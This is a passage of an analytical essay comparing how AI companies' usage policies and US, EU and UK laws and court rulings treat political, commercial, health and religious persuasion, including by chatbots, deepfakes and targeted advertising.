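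Google has different reasons for including these subjects. According to an older MediaPost article, *Google Defines Its Commitment To Ad Targeting And Data Transparency*, the company wanted to avoid exploiting people's hardships and to keep advertising away from their identity and beliefs. Health presumably falls under hardship, and religion and politics under identity. Pinterest is more concerned with how the recipient feels, and considers it wrong to target people in a way that suggests the advertiser knows something sensitive about them.

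Until January 2022, Meta let advertisers select people by their apparent interest in causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, religion, politics, race or sexual orientation, with options such as "Catholic Church", "Jewish holidays" and "chemotherapy". Meta inferred these interests from what people did on its platforms. It removed the options after civil rights experts and others warned that advertisers could abuse them. Advertisers could still upload their own lists and ask Meta to find similar people, which Google doesn't allow for sensitive subjects.

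Politics is sometimes an exception to these bans. X lets certified campaign advertisers in the United States target people by political affiliation or belief, but makes no such exception for churches that want to find Christians or clinics that want to find diabetics. American campaigns already sort voters by party when they knock on doors, which may explain why X allows this.

When Meta introduced generative tools for writing and illustrating advertisements in 2023, it barred their use for advertisements about politics and social issues, housing, jobs, credit, health, pharmaceuticals and financial services. The company said it wanted to understand the risks and build safeguards first, and OpenAI said much the same about campaigning two months later. Religion was not on Meta's list, although the company treated it as sensitive when advertisers were choosing an audience.

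An advertiser can reach people with a sensitive trait without targeting that trait. WordStream, which sells advertising software, points out that Google's customers can place advertisements beside political content or articles about Alzheimer's disease. OpenAI's system picks advertisements partly from the current conversation and, if the user leaves personalization on, from past chats and saved memories. The advertiser never sees the conversation, chats or memories. OpenAI's terms also provide for a tool that adapts an advertisement's wording to the conversation.

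### From buying space to using a model

Brand safety matters little when someone uses a model to write. On a social network, a religious advertisement may appear beside a car advertisement, and the car maker may complain. If a pastor drafts a sermon with Claude, no other company's name appears next to it, and the congregation may not know that a model was involved. An AI company might still worry about its reputation if a chatbot became notorious, but that would be a reason to avoid anything embarrassing, whether or not it harmed anyone. In its advertising policy, OpenAI reserves the right to decline advertisements that conflict with its "business interests" or "competitive position". A newspaper might do the same with its advertising pages, but a company would need a much stronger justification to use this reason to decide which arguments its customers may write.

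Payment for reach is a stronger consideration. TikTok distinguishes between posting a political opinion and paying to show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. One worry about paid reach is that the richer side can buy more attention without having a better case. Someone who pays OpenAI or Anthropic for a model gets text but must still find an audience for it.

The difference shrinks when a chatbot holds the conversations. Campaigns have always needed volunteers or paid staff to talk to thousands of people, and enthusiasm was hard to buy. With a model, a campaign that has a list of people to contact can pay for the conversations directly, so its budget largely determines how many people it reaches. But a model is also much cheaper than a staff, so it may help a poor campaign catch up with a rich one. Whichever effect is larger, the same worry applies outside politics, since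 a wealthy church can outspend a small congregation.

Another concern is that advertisements reach people who did not ask for them. A user who asks ChatGPT for the best case for Candidate X, or for Islam, has asked for the answer, while someone who receives an automated letter has not asked for it, whoever wrote it. This concern therefore supports limits on contacting strangers, which would apply equally to churches, campaigns, shops and clinics, but it does not support stopping any of them from answering people who ask.

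Advertising rules about vulnerable users may carry over best to chatbots. OpenAI withholds even honest advertisements from a user who is grieving, although grieving people can still make ordinary purchases. A developer could apply the same caution to persuasion by having a chatbot stop asking for commitments once someone reveals a crisis. This would lose a shop a few sales, but it would affect a church more seriously, because many people turn to religion when they are bereaved, and a chatbot that withdrew then would fail those who had come for comfort. The developer could let the chatbot offer consolation and postpone any invitation to baptism, though some believers would regard the two as inseparable.

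OpenAI's own products are blurring the line between advertisement and conversation. Its terms define a "Business Agent" as a sponsored conversation in which users talk to an AI-generated representative of an advertiser. Users can already message some advertisers through their advertisements. If the shop ran its chatbot this way, a customer would see an advertisement she hadn't requested, choose to click on it and then have a conversation she had asked for. The advertising rules would bar the church's chatbot from advertising this way.

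## Which subjects do election, consumer and AI laws single out?

Legislatures rarely treat the four kinds of persuasion alike. Most laws on persuasion are meant to protect buyers or voters, so they usually don't cover a church that asks for neither money nor votes. Health persuasion faces extra rules, mainly when someone is selling a product or treatment. Laws about personal data or a technique such as robocalling tend to apply to everyone. Religious persuasion has its own rules mostly in broadcasting, where Britain and Ireland explicitly restrict missionaries.

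### Bots, phone calls and false claims in the United States

Since 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so win a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, and all four chatbots' operators do this. If all four hid the bot and lied, the shop and the campaign could be liable, but the church could not, because a baptism is neither a commercial transaction nor a vote. The clinic would probably not be liable either if its vaccine were free.

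Even for sales and votes, the law applies only if a bot's operator also intends to deceive people about the content, so a bot that poses as a campaign volunteer but tells the truth about the ballot measure may be lawful. *California AB 410* (2025) would have added duties for anyone whose bot communicates autonomously, without limiting them to sales and votes. The last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB410* is a committee's decision in August 2025 to hold the bill. Under a separate California rule, in force since 2025, a health provider that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

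The national Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened in 2003, lets people refuse sales calls but not calls from political campaigns or charities. A shop may not call registered numbers unless it has permission or an existing relationship with the customer, while a campaign or a church may. Whether a clinic may call depends on if it is selling a service or only giving information. Privacy alone doesn't explain the exemptions, since a missionary's call at dinner time may be as unwelcome as a salesman's. When telemarketers challenged the exemptions, a federal appeals court accepted in 2004 that sales calls were more intrusive and more prone to abuse than the exempt calls.

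The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts robocalls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, and in February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Except in emergencies, callers need the recipient's prior consent to use such a voice on a mobile phone, whatever the call is about. A church would need consent to evangelise this way, for example. On landlines, nonprofit and noncommercial callers may make a few such calls without consent. The FCC's ruling carries less weight since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the agency's interpretation of the Act. The FCC's ruling also doesn't cover text chatbots.

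American law treats these subjects most differently in whether it requires claims to be true. The FTC can act against deceptive claims in commerce, and it expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. For health claims it expects reliable scientific evidence, which generally means randomized controlled trials. If the shop has evidence and adds a disclaimer that the Food and Drug Administration hasn't evaluated the claim, it may say that its supplement supports healthy joints, but not that it treats arthritis. These rules don't apply to an activist who warns that a vaccine causes infertility but sells nothing, because the activist isn't engaged in commerce. The FTC's general authority also doesn't cover most nonprofits, which excludes churches and possibly the clinic.

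Candidates face almost no such review. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's advertisement, even one they know to be false. The Federal Election Commission checks who paid for campaign messages, not whether they are true. It does enforce a narrow ban on candidates fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent, and confirmed in 2024 that the ban applies when they use AI.

An American shop must therefore be able to support its health claims about knees, while a candidate need not support a claim about taxes. OpenAI's usage policy does nearly the opposite, banning the campaign's chatbot, whose claims the law barely regulates, and allowing the shop's.

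### Election deepfakes in the courts

More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in elections. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, noted that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no emerging consensus among the states.

California's AB 2839, one of the broadest election deepfake laws, prohibited "materially deceptive" audio or video that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satirists could avoid liability only by attaching a disclaimer.

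Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law with the satirical site Babylon Bee and another humorist. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down. Judge John Mendez agreed that deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections. But he found that the law singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker, and that California had not tried less restrictive remedies first.

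The finding on viewpoint is the most useful for comparing persuasion rules. AB 2839 applied to fakes that might hurt a candidate but not to those that might help one. It could prohibit a faked video of a senator taking a bribe, but not one of the same senator pulling a child from a river. Although the law protected every candidate regardless of party, it favoured praise over criticism.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that would target falsehoods that actually interfere with voting, or demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. The state could also let only the candidates who were harmed sue, or it could pay for public education and rely on fact-checking. He also criticized the compulsory disclaimer, which would have filled the whole screen in many of the videos and "would kill the joke".

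Mendez also ruled against a companion law that month, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, defended the AB 2655 ruling in a March 2026 brief, arguing partly that federal law already shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to their page *Kohls v. Bonta*.

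Election laws in Hawaii and Montana have also lost in court. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that a federal judge had struck down Hawaii's ban on materially deceptive election media, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker. Montana required disclaimers and backed them with civil penalties and criminal prosecution. A political action committee that had sent out AI-generated mailers without disclaimers sued. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* describes a filing in which a state official said that the mailers were satire and had not needed disclaimers. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that the judge sided with the committee in September 2026. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge in January 2025, but only because one plaintiff lacked standing and the other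 had waited too long to ask for an injunction.

All these laws concern elections. They don't cover a faked video of a bishop renouncing his faith or a paediatrician condemning a vaccine. Anyone harmed by such a video must rely on laws that apply whatever the subject, such as defamation or fraud.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a ban that applies to every subject and a special category for elections. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

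1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses one of the listed techniques.
3. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as manipulative behaviour a model learned in training, although the guidelines exempt incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly and says that "lawful persuasion" falls outside it.

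The condition about harm makes this conduct rule apply less evenly across subjects than it seems to. The main harms on the Commission's list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Suppose the church's chatbot deceives a lonely widow into joining. Handing over her savings would be a harm on the list. But if she stays, gives nothing and is content, it would be hard to prove any harm that Article 5 recognizes, even though she has suffered what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. A false claim about insulin leads much more directly to a measurable injury.

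A second ban in Article 5 protects people whose age, disability or "specific socio-economic situation" makes them vulnerable. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still violate the first ban. The guidelines list religious minorities as an example of a vulnerable group. A missionary organisation that used AI to exploit a minority's precarious position would therefore risk violating the second ban if significant harm was likely, a risk it wouldn't run with the majority. The Commission also gives health, education and elections, but not religion, as examples of sensitive contexts in which a provider can't easily excuse a model's accidental falsehoods.

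Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, has a separate entry for elections. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, but not tools whose output voters don't encounter directly. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers must assess and control the risks before selling a system. The Act's *Recital 62* gives the purpose as preventing harm to democracy and the rule of law, and undue external interference with the right to vote.

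These obligations are not yet in force because an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

Under the Commission's examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the campaign's chatbot would be high-risk because it talks to voters to win their support for a policy. Software that targets political advertisements and applications that match voters to parties would also be high-risk. A system that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver would not be, nor would an election authority's neutral information service. OpenAI's ban would still cover slogans written for separate segments of voters, because the ban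 depends on scale, whereas the Commission's test is whether voters deal with the machine directly.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines by the pro-democracy group European Partnership for Democracy, points out that such a chatbot stays out of the category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice, but may count as a voting-advice tool without them. The group wants the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, to state which safeguards are sufficient. That would help OpenAI, whose model will give the general case for a candidate to a voter who asks to be persuaded.

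The AI Act also has a simpler disclosure rule than California's. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact with people, whether a church's chatbot or a shop's, so that those people know they are dealing with AI.

### Political advertising and personal data in Europe

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from parties, candidates and other political actors, and anyone else's messages if they are designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. Publishers must label these advertisements, name the sponsor, and disclose any targeting. Online targeting with personal data requires the person's explicit consent, and nobody may profile people for this purpose by religion, political opinion or health. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising in the three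 months before an election or referendum.

The regulation covers a church's advertisement against an abortion referendum but not its invitation to an Easter service. It covers the clinic's vaccination appeal only if the appeal turns into lobbying for a new law. The regulation's stated aims are to keep the single market in political advertising working properly and to protect fundamental rights, especially privacy. Lawmakers chose transparency and limits on targeting instead of a ban.

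Europeans have nevertheless ended up with something close to a ban on political advertising on the largest platforms. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google said the definition of political advertising was too broad, and Meta complained of unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. The withdrawal applies to every party, but it probably hurts a new party more than one whose leaders are on the evening news. It also shows how a law that sets conditions on advertising about one subject can lead companies to stop selling those advertisements while they continue to sell commercial ones.

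The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with the sensitive data that EU privacy law protects, including data on political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and health. The ban depends on the data used to choose the audience rather than the subject of the advertisement. A shop selling rosaries and a church promoting its sermons are both barred from using such profiling to target Catholics, but either may target people who seem to like hiking. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers warn that targeted advertising can exploit people's vulnerabilities, feed disinformation campaigns and discriminate against groups.

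That ban covers advertising on platforms. A chatbot that writes to its operator's own list of contacts falls under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's basic privacy law. Organisations generally need explicit consent or another specific justification to process data about faith, politics or health. A limited exception lets nonprofits with a religious, political or philosophical aim process such data about their members, former members and regular contacts. This exception allows the church to keep a record of a lapsed parishioner but not of a stranger.

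The EU's highest court applied the predecessor of this law to missionaries in 2018. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances, without asking them. The court held that data protection rules applied to the notes, and that the religious community shared responsibility for them with the members who preached. A chatbot that stores the religious doubts of each person it talks to keeps more notes of the same kind.

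The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, but it doesn't cover misleading sermons or political manifestos. EU rules for medicines are stricter. Companies may not advertise prescription drugs to the public, but manufacturers may run vaccination campaigns that national authorities have approved. Lawmakers evidently allowed this exception because they considered the message good for public health.

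### Politics, faith and medicine in British broadcasting

Britain's rules on television and radio advertising are the fullest example of law that singles out particular subjects. They combine the Communications Act 2003 with an advertising code that has separate sections on political matters, faith and medicine.

Britain bans political advertising on television and radio. The ban covers any advertisement from a party or other organisation whose aims are mainly political, and any advertisement with a political aim, such as changing a law in Britain or abroad. Parties receive free broadcasts instead. The ban is meant to stop wealthy interests from buying influence over public debate.

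Religious organisations may advertise, but the limits make proselytizing difficult. A church can announce its services, but it can't present its beliefs as the one true faith, warn of the consequences of lacking faith, urge the audience to change their beliefs, or play on the fears of the vulnerable. The section also covers philosophies and equivalent systems of belief, so a humanist society faces the same limits. The rules are meant to protect vulnerable people and the young, and to avoid damaging relations between faiths.

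Medical advertisers must meet evidence and authorization requirements. They may make medicinal claims only for licensed products, and they may not advertise prescription medicines to the public. The shop can sell its supplement under the ordinary rules against misleading claims if it makes only permitted health claims.

Outside broadcasting, the British code for posters, newspapers and online advertising exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. A political claim too controversial for television can therefore run on a website without any regulator checking its truth, though since 2023 much digital campaign material has had to name its promoter. The code has no separate section on religion, but the Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces it, still scrutinises claims about healing. In 2012 it objected to a leaflet from a Christian group in Bath that named asthma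 and depression among the conditions God can heal.

The European Court of Human Rights has upheld broadcasting bans on both political and religious advertising. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), an animal-rights group tried to buy television time for an advertisement about the treatment of primates, but broadcasters refused because the group's aims were political. The group argued that a ban meant for rich parties shouldn't silence a small charity. The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It gave weight to Parliament's careful study, the group's freedom to use other media, and the difficulty of deciding case by case which political advertisers were harmless.

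*Murphy v. Ireland* (2003) concerned a pastor in Dublin who wanted to advertise on local radio a film about the evidence for Christ's resurrection. Irish law banned broadcast advertisements with a religious aim, however mild. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the ban did not violate the pastor's right to freedom of expression. It allowed governments more room to restrict speech that may offend deep religious convictions than speech on political questions, partly because Europeans share no common view of what such offence involves. The court also accepted that banning advertisements from all faiths was fairer than letting an official choose which ones to allow, and that unrestricted advertising would favour the churches with the most members and money.

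The pastor therefore lost partly because his subject was religion, an argument that runs counter to OpenAI's usage policy. Both judgments also relied on the special power of radio and television. They would support a similar ban on chatbots only if chatbots have comparable power over their audience, which experiments would have to test.

Ireland has since relaxed its law but kept the part about conversion. Its Broadcasting Act 2009 bans advertisements that address the merits "or otherwise" of holding a religious belief or joining a religious organisation. Because of the words "or otherwise", the ban applies equally to an atheist group, unlike Amazon's rule on religious advocacy.

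### The laws side by side

| Law | Political | Commercial | Health | Religious | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Covers deceptive bots that seek votes | Covers deceptive bots that seek sales | Covers sales only | Leaves out conversion | Stop undisclosed bots from deceiving buyers and voters |
| US Do Not Call rules | Exempt | Cover sales calls | Cover sales calls | Exempt charities, including churches | Protect privacy and curb abusive telemarketing |
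| US robocall law, for AI voices on mobile phones | Requires consent | Requires consent | Requires consent | Requires consent | Protect privacy |
| US law on deceptive commerce | Leaves out candidates' claims | Requires a reasonable basis for claims | Requires scientific evidence from sellers | Leaves out doctrine | Prevent deception in commerce |
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | Banned deceptive fakes that could harm candidates or confidence in results | No rule | No rule | No rule | Protect free and fair elections |
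| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation | Bans harmful manipulation | Bans harmful manipulation | Bans harmful manipulation | Protect autonomy and well-being |
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) (from December 2027) | Lists systems meant to influence votes as high-risk | No rule | No rule | No rule | Protect the right to vote, democracy and the rule of law |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Requires labels and limits targeting | No rule | Applies only to advocacy on votes or laws | Applies only to advocacy on votes or laws | Support the single market and protect fundamental rights |
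| EU Digital Services Act, on advertising | Bans profiling by political opinion | Allows profiling by ordinary interests | Bans profiling by health | Bans profiling by belief | Prevent manipulation and discrimination |
| UK broadcasting rules | Ban advertising | Ban misleading claims | Require licences and evidence | Allow advertising but not calls to convert | Keep money from distorting debate; prevent harm to health; protect the vulnerable and relations between faiths |

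## When may a government single out a subject of speech?

Judge Mendez struck down California's deepfake law because it singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker. He took those categories from the Supreme Court's decisions on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion. People who argue about usage policies borrow most of their vocabulary from the same decisions. But the First Amendment binds only governments, including villages, public universities and city bus services, so OpenAI doesn't violate it by banning campaign chatbots, and neither does Amazon by refusing religious advocacy.

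### What a private company may refuse

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court gave private companies some protection against governments that want to make them neutral. Texas had forbidden large social media platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had also restricted moderation. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a company choosing posts for its main feed is speaking, much like an editor choosing opinion pieces, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinion. Texas said it was preventing "viewpoint discrimination", but Kagan replied that the Court uses that phrase for what governments may not do, whereas Texas was using it to stop private companies from deciding what views to convey. The Court didn't finally decide whether either law was valid, and sent both cases back because the lower courts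 hadn't considered everything the laws covered.

It is unclear how far this protects AI companies. Kagan suggested that passing on direct messages may involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, perhaps too little to count as expression. When a campaign uses OpenAI's model to write letters to its own mailing list, the model writes the letters, but they don't become part of anything OpenAI publishes. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the Court's reasoning protects a company's choices about training data and guardrails. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) replies that chatbots are interactive services with far weaker protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, wondered whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a language model to decide what is "hateful". According to Lyons (2026), in *Should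 the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech was "not prepared" to call it speech at that early stage, and the case then settled.

A lawsuit over Anthropic's usage policy didn't resolve the matter either. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, notes in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that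 the judge left open whether a company's choices about how its technology may be used are protected speech. A state law ordering AI companies to serve churches and campaigns on equal terms would raise that question.

### Strict scrutiny

The level of scrutiny courts apply to a law on speech depends on the type of speech and how the law affects it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most demanding level, *strict scrutiny*, requires the government to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts normally apply this test to content-based laws, and few pass it.

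The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the Arizona town in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, although three justices would have relied on a narrower argument. The town said its sign rules protected its appearance and kept drivers safe, but a church's small directional signs are no uglier or more distracting than the large ideological signs the town allowed. A state that copied OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots would almost certainly fail the same test. The state has a compelling interest in honest elections, but the ban also covers honest campaigners, and a law against deceiving voters would not restrict them.

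In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court narrowed the range of laws that count as content-based. Austin allowed businesses to convert signs on their own premises to digital displays, but not signs advertising something located elsewhere. Billboard companies argued that the rule was content-based because an official had to read a sign to apply it. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the message mattered only for determining whether the sign was on the same premises as what it advertised. The rule applied regardless of the subject advertised. Laws like this face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important public interest and a reasonably close fit, but not the least restrictive option. A state could therefore defend a cap on automated messages much more easily than a ban on automated messages about elections.

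Judges are stricter still about viewpoint-based laws. Kagan gave two reasons in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about therapy. Favouring one side distorts the debate through which people try to find the truth, and it suggests that officials are acting out of hostility to an idea. When a law restricts a subject without creating that danger, she wrote, the Court has often been less strict, as it was in 2024 about a restriction on trademarks. In her view, the difference between banning a subject and banning a side matters more than *Reed* alone implies.

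Some categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and "fighting words" likely to provoke violence, have traditionally received little protection. Even within these categories, a government may not punish only the insults it disagrees with. OpenAI's rule on ISIS pamphlets would be viewpoint-based if a state adopted it, although a state can prosecute recruiters under laws against incitement or helping terrorist organisations.

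### A lower standard for selling things

Commercial speech gets less protection. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a New York regulator had banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The ban began during the fuel shortage of the 1970s, and the regulator kept it afterwards to save energy. The Supreme Court devised a test with four steps:

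1. Does the advertisement concern a lawful activity, without being misleading? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The regulator passed the first three steps but failed the fourth, because its ban also stopped utilities from promoting efficient appliances that would have saved energy. The Court has since relaxed the fourth step to require only a reasonable fit between a restriction and its purpose.

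If the shop's chatbot falsely tells customers that its supplement cures arthritis, the shop fails the first step of the test. If the chatbot tells the truth, the government needs a good reason to silence it, but not a compelling one. The Court justified this lower standard by arguing that sellers know their products well enough to check their claims, and that the profit motive makes them hard to scare into silence. Neither reason applies to the church, which can't check its claims about heaven. But the second may apply to a well-funded campaign with a chatbot about as well as it applies to a shop.

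### Is religion a subject or a viewpoint?

The Supreme Court has treated the exclusion of religious speech as discrimination against a viewpoint, even though religion seems to be a subject. In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (1995), the university paid printers' bills for student publications but refused to pay for *Wide Awake*, a Christian paper, because it promoted a belief about "a deity or an ultimate reality". The paper discussed subjects such as racism, stress and eating disorders. Other student papers could get money to write about these subjects, so the Court held, by five votes to four, that the university was discriminating against a religious viewpoint on them.

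The dissenting justices objected that the rule treated Christians, Muslims and atheists alike. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied for the majority that silencing several voices distorts a debate in several ways instead of making it fair. He also conceded that the distinction between a subject and a viewpoint isn't precise, since religion is both a vast field of inquiry and a standpoint from which people discuss other subjects.

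Two federal appeals courts then reached opposite results about advertising on buses. The Archdiocese of Washington wanted to run a Christmas advertisement with the slogan "Find the Perfect Gift". D.C. Circuit Breaker's *Court Upholds Ban on Religious Ads on Metro Buses* describes a picture of three shepherds under a star, with text directing people to a church website. Washington's transit authority refused the advertisement under a guideline against those that "promote or oppose any religion, religious practice or belief". The authority had adopted broad subject bans after controversial advertising interfered with its service, and wanted to avoid deciding case by case which advertisements were harmless. The D.C. Circuit (2018) upheld the refusal, finding that the authority had excluded religion as a subject, not the archdiocese's viewpoint on a permitted subject.

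The Archdiocese of Washington (2018) argued, when asking the full court to rehear the case, that Amazon or Macy's could have run the same advertisement with reindeer instead of shepherds. A dissent in *Archdiocese of Wash. v. Wash. Metro. Area Transit Auth* agreed that the authority allowed others to discuss charity and how to spend Christmas, and pointed out that the Supreme Court had rejected, in three cases about religion, the defence that a whole subject was excluded. The comparison with Macy's is strong if the subject is Christmas, but weaker if the subject is what the advertiser wants people to do, since a department store wants them to buy something and a church wants them to worship.

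In the other case, an atheist group proposed an advertisement that contained only the word "Atheists" and the group's name and website (Justia, *Northeastern Pennsylvania Freethought Society v. County of Lackawanna Transit System*, 2019). The county's transit system, which had accepted religious advertising for decades (ACLU of Pennsylvania, 2019), rejected it and later banned any advertisement promoting the existence or non-existence of a deity. A chess club could presumably have advertised its name and website. The appeals court ruled for the atheist group by two votes to one, holding that a ban on speech about religion "discriminates on the basis of viewpoint" (Religion Clause, *Third Circuit*, 2019).

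The Supreme Court declined to review the Washington case in 2020. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that the archdiocese should have won, but that the case was a poor one to hear because a justice was recused. In 2024 another appeals court ruled against Tampa's transit agency, which had rejected a local synagogue's bus advertisement for "Chanukah on Ice." The judges found that the agency's ban on advertisements that "primarily promote a religious faith" gave its staff no workable standard, and they did not decide whether the ban discriminated by viewpoint.

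If a bus agency adopted OpenAI's ban on advertisements that "meaningfully" refer to religion, the ban would probably survive in the D.C. Circuit and fail in the Third. The circuits' disagreement also complicates any comparison of rival advertisers. A grieving widow, for example, might turn to a church, an atheist group or a secular counselling service. A company that excludes advertisements from both the church and the atheist group is neutral between them, but it still helps the counselling service.

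### Politics on buses and at polling stations

The Supreme Court has allowed a city to refuse political advertisements while accepting commercial ones. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), an Ohio city sold advertising space inside its transit vehicles to banks, shops, cigarette companies and churches, but not to Harry Lehman, who was running for the state legislature. Lehman lost 5–4. Four justices reasoned that the city was running a business, that it could avoid any appearance of favouring a candidate, and that passengers were a captive audience. Justice William O. Douglas cast the fifth vote because he thought captive passengers should be protected from such messages.

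Shaker Heights accepted advertisements from shops and churches but not from campaigns, which is almost the same line that OpenAI's usage policy draws. The argument about favouritism also applies to OpenAI, since it can't favour a candidate in choosing campaign customers if it turns every campaign away. The argument about captive passengers doesn't apply, because someone who is tired of a chatbot can stop replying, whereas a commuter may be stuck facing a poster until her stop.

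A ban on political speech also has to define "political". In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a Minnesota law against wearing any "political" badge, button or other insignia at a polling station. Election staff had temporarily stopped Andrew Cilek from voting because he wore a T-shirt supporting the Tea Party, a conservative movement, and a button that said "Please I.D. Me". The Court accepted that a state may keep campaigning out of polling stations, but it struck down the law by seven votes to two because officials had no sensible way of deciding what it covered. The state's lawyer had told the Court that a shirt with the text of the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, could be political, but one with the text of the First Amendment would be allowed.

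The Sixth Circuit applied this reasoning to a bus agency near Detroit in 2020. The agency had refused an advertisement offering help to people leaving Islam, partly because it classified the message as political. The court ruled that the agency's ban on political advertising was too vague to apply consistently, and that a separate ban on holding groups up to scorn or ridicule discriminated by viewpoint.

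OpenAI avoids much of this problem by defining campaigning in terms of candidates, parties and ballot measures, though it leaves "lobbying" undefined. Anthropic's 2024 ban on advocating any political "issue or position" was much closer to Minnesota's law.

### One permit for every caller

The nearest precedent for a single rule covering all four chatbots comes from Stratton, a village in Ohio. The village required anyone promoting a "cause" door to door to get a permit from the mayor's office first. The permit was free, and the mayor didn't choose between causes. Jehovah's Witnesses believed their authority to preach came from Scripture, so they refused to apply and sued. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by eight votes to one.

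The Court accepted that the village had good reasons to prevent fraud and crime and protect residents' privacy, but thought the permit requirement served them poorly. The requirement covered people who asked for no money, deprived callers of their anonymity, burdened those whose religion or politics forbade them to seek official permission, and prevented anyone from speaking to neighbours spontaneously. Criminals could also knock without a permit. The Court suggested that the village would have had a better case if it had required permits only for commercial visits and requests for money.

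Equal treatment was therefore not enough to save the rule, and a rule that singled out sellers might have survived. But the case doesn't show that every uniform rule is bad. The Court objected to making people ask permission to speak, which is a heavier burden than a duty not to lie. It did not object to Stratton's other method of protecting privacy, which let residents choose. They could put up a "No Solicitation" sign and fill in a form listing the callers they would still accept, with suggestions including Jehovah's Witnesses, political candidates, food salesmen and trick-or-treaters. A company could offer people a similar choice about chatbots, instead of deciding for them whether religious persuasion is more of a nuisance than commercial persuasion.

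The analogy has limits. The Court was protecting conversations between people, and a person can visit only so many houses in an evening. Someone who needs a commercial model to talk to ten thousand households is buying a service, not asking permission to speak. Anonymity also looks less attractive when the recipient can't tell whether the visitor is human.

### Talk therapy and health advice

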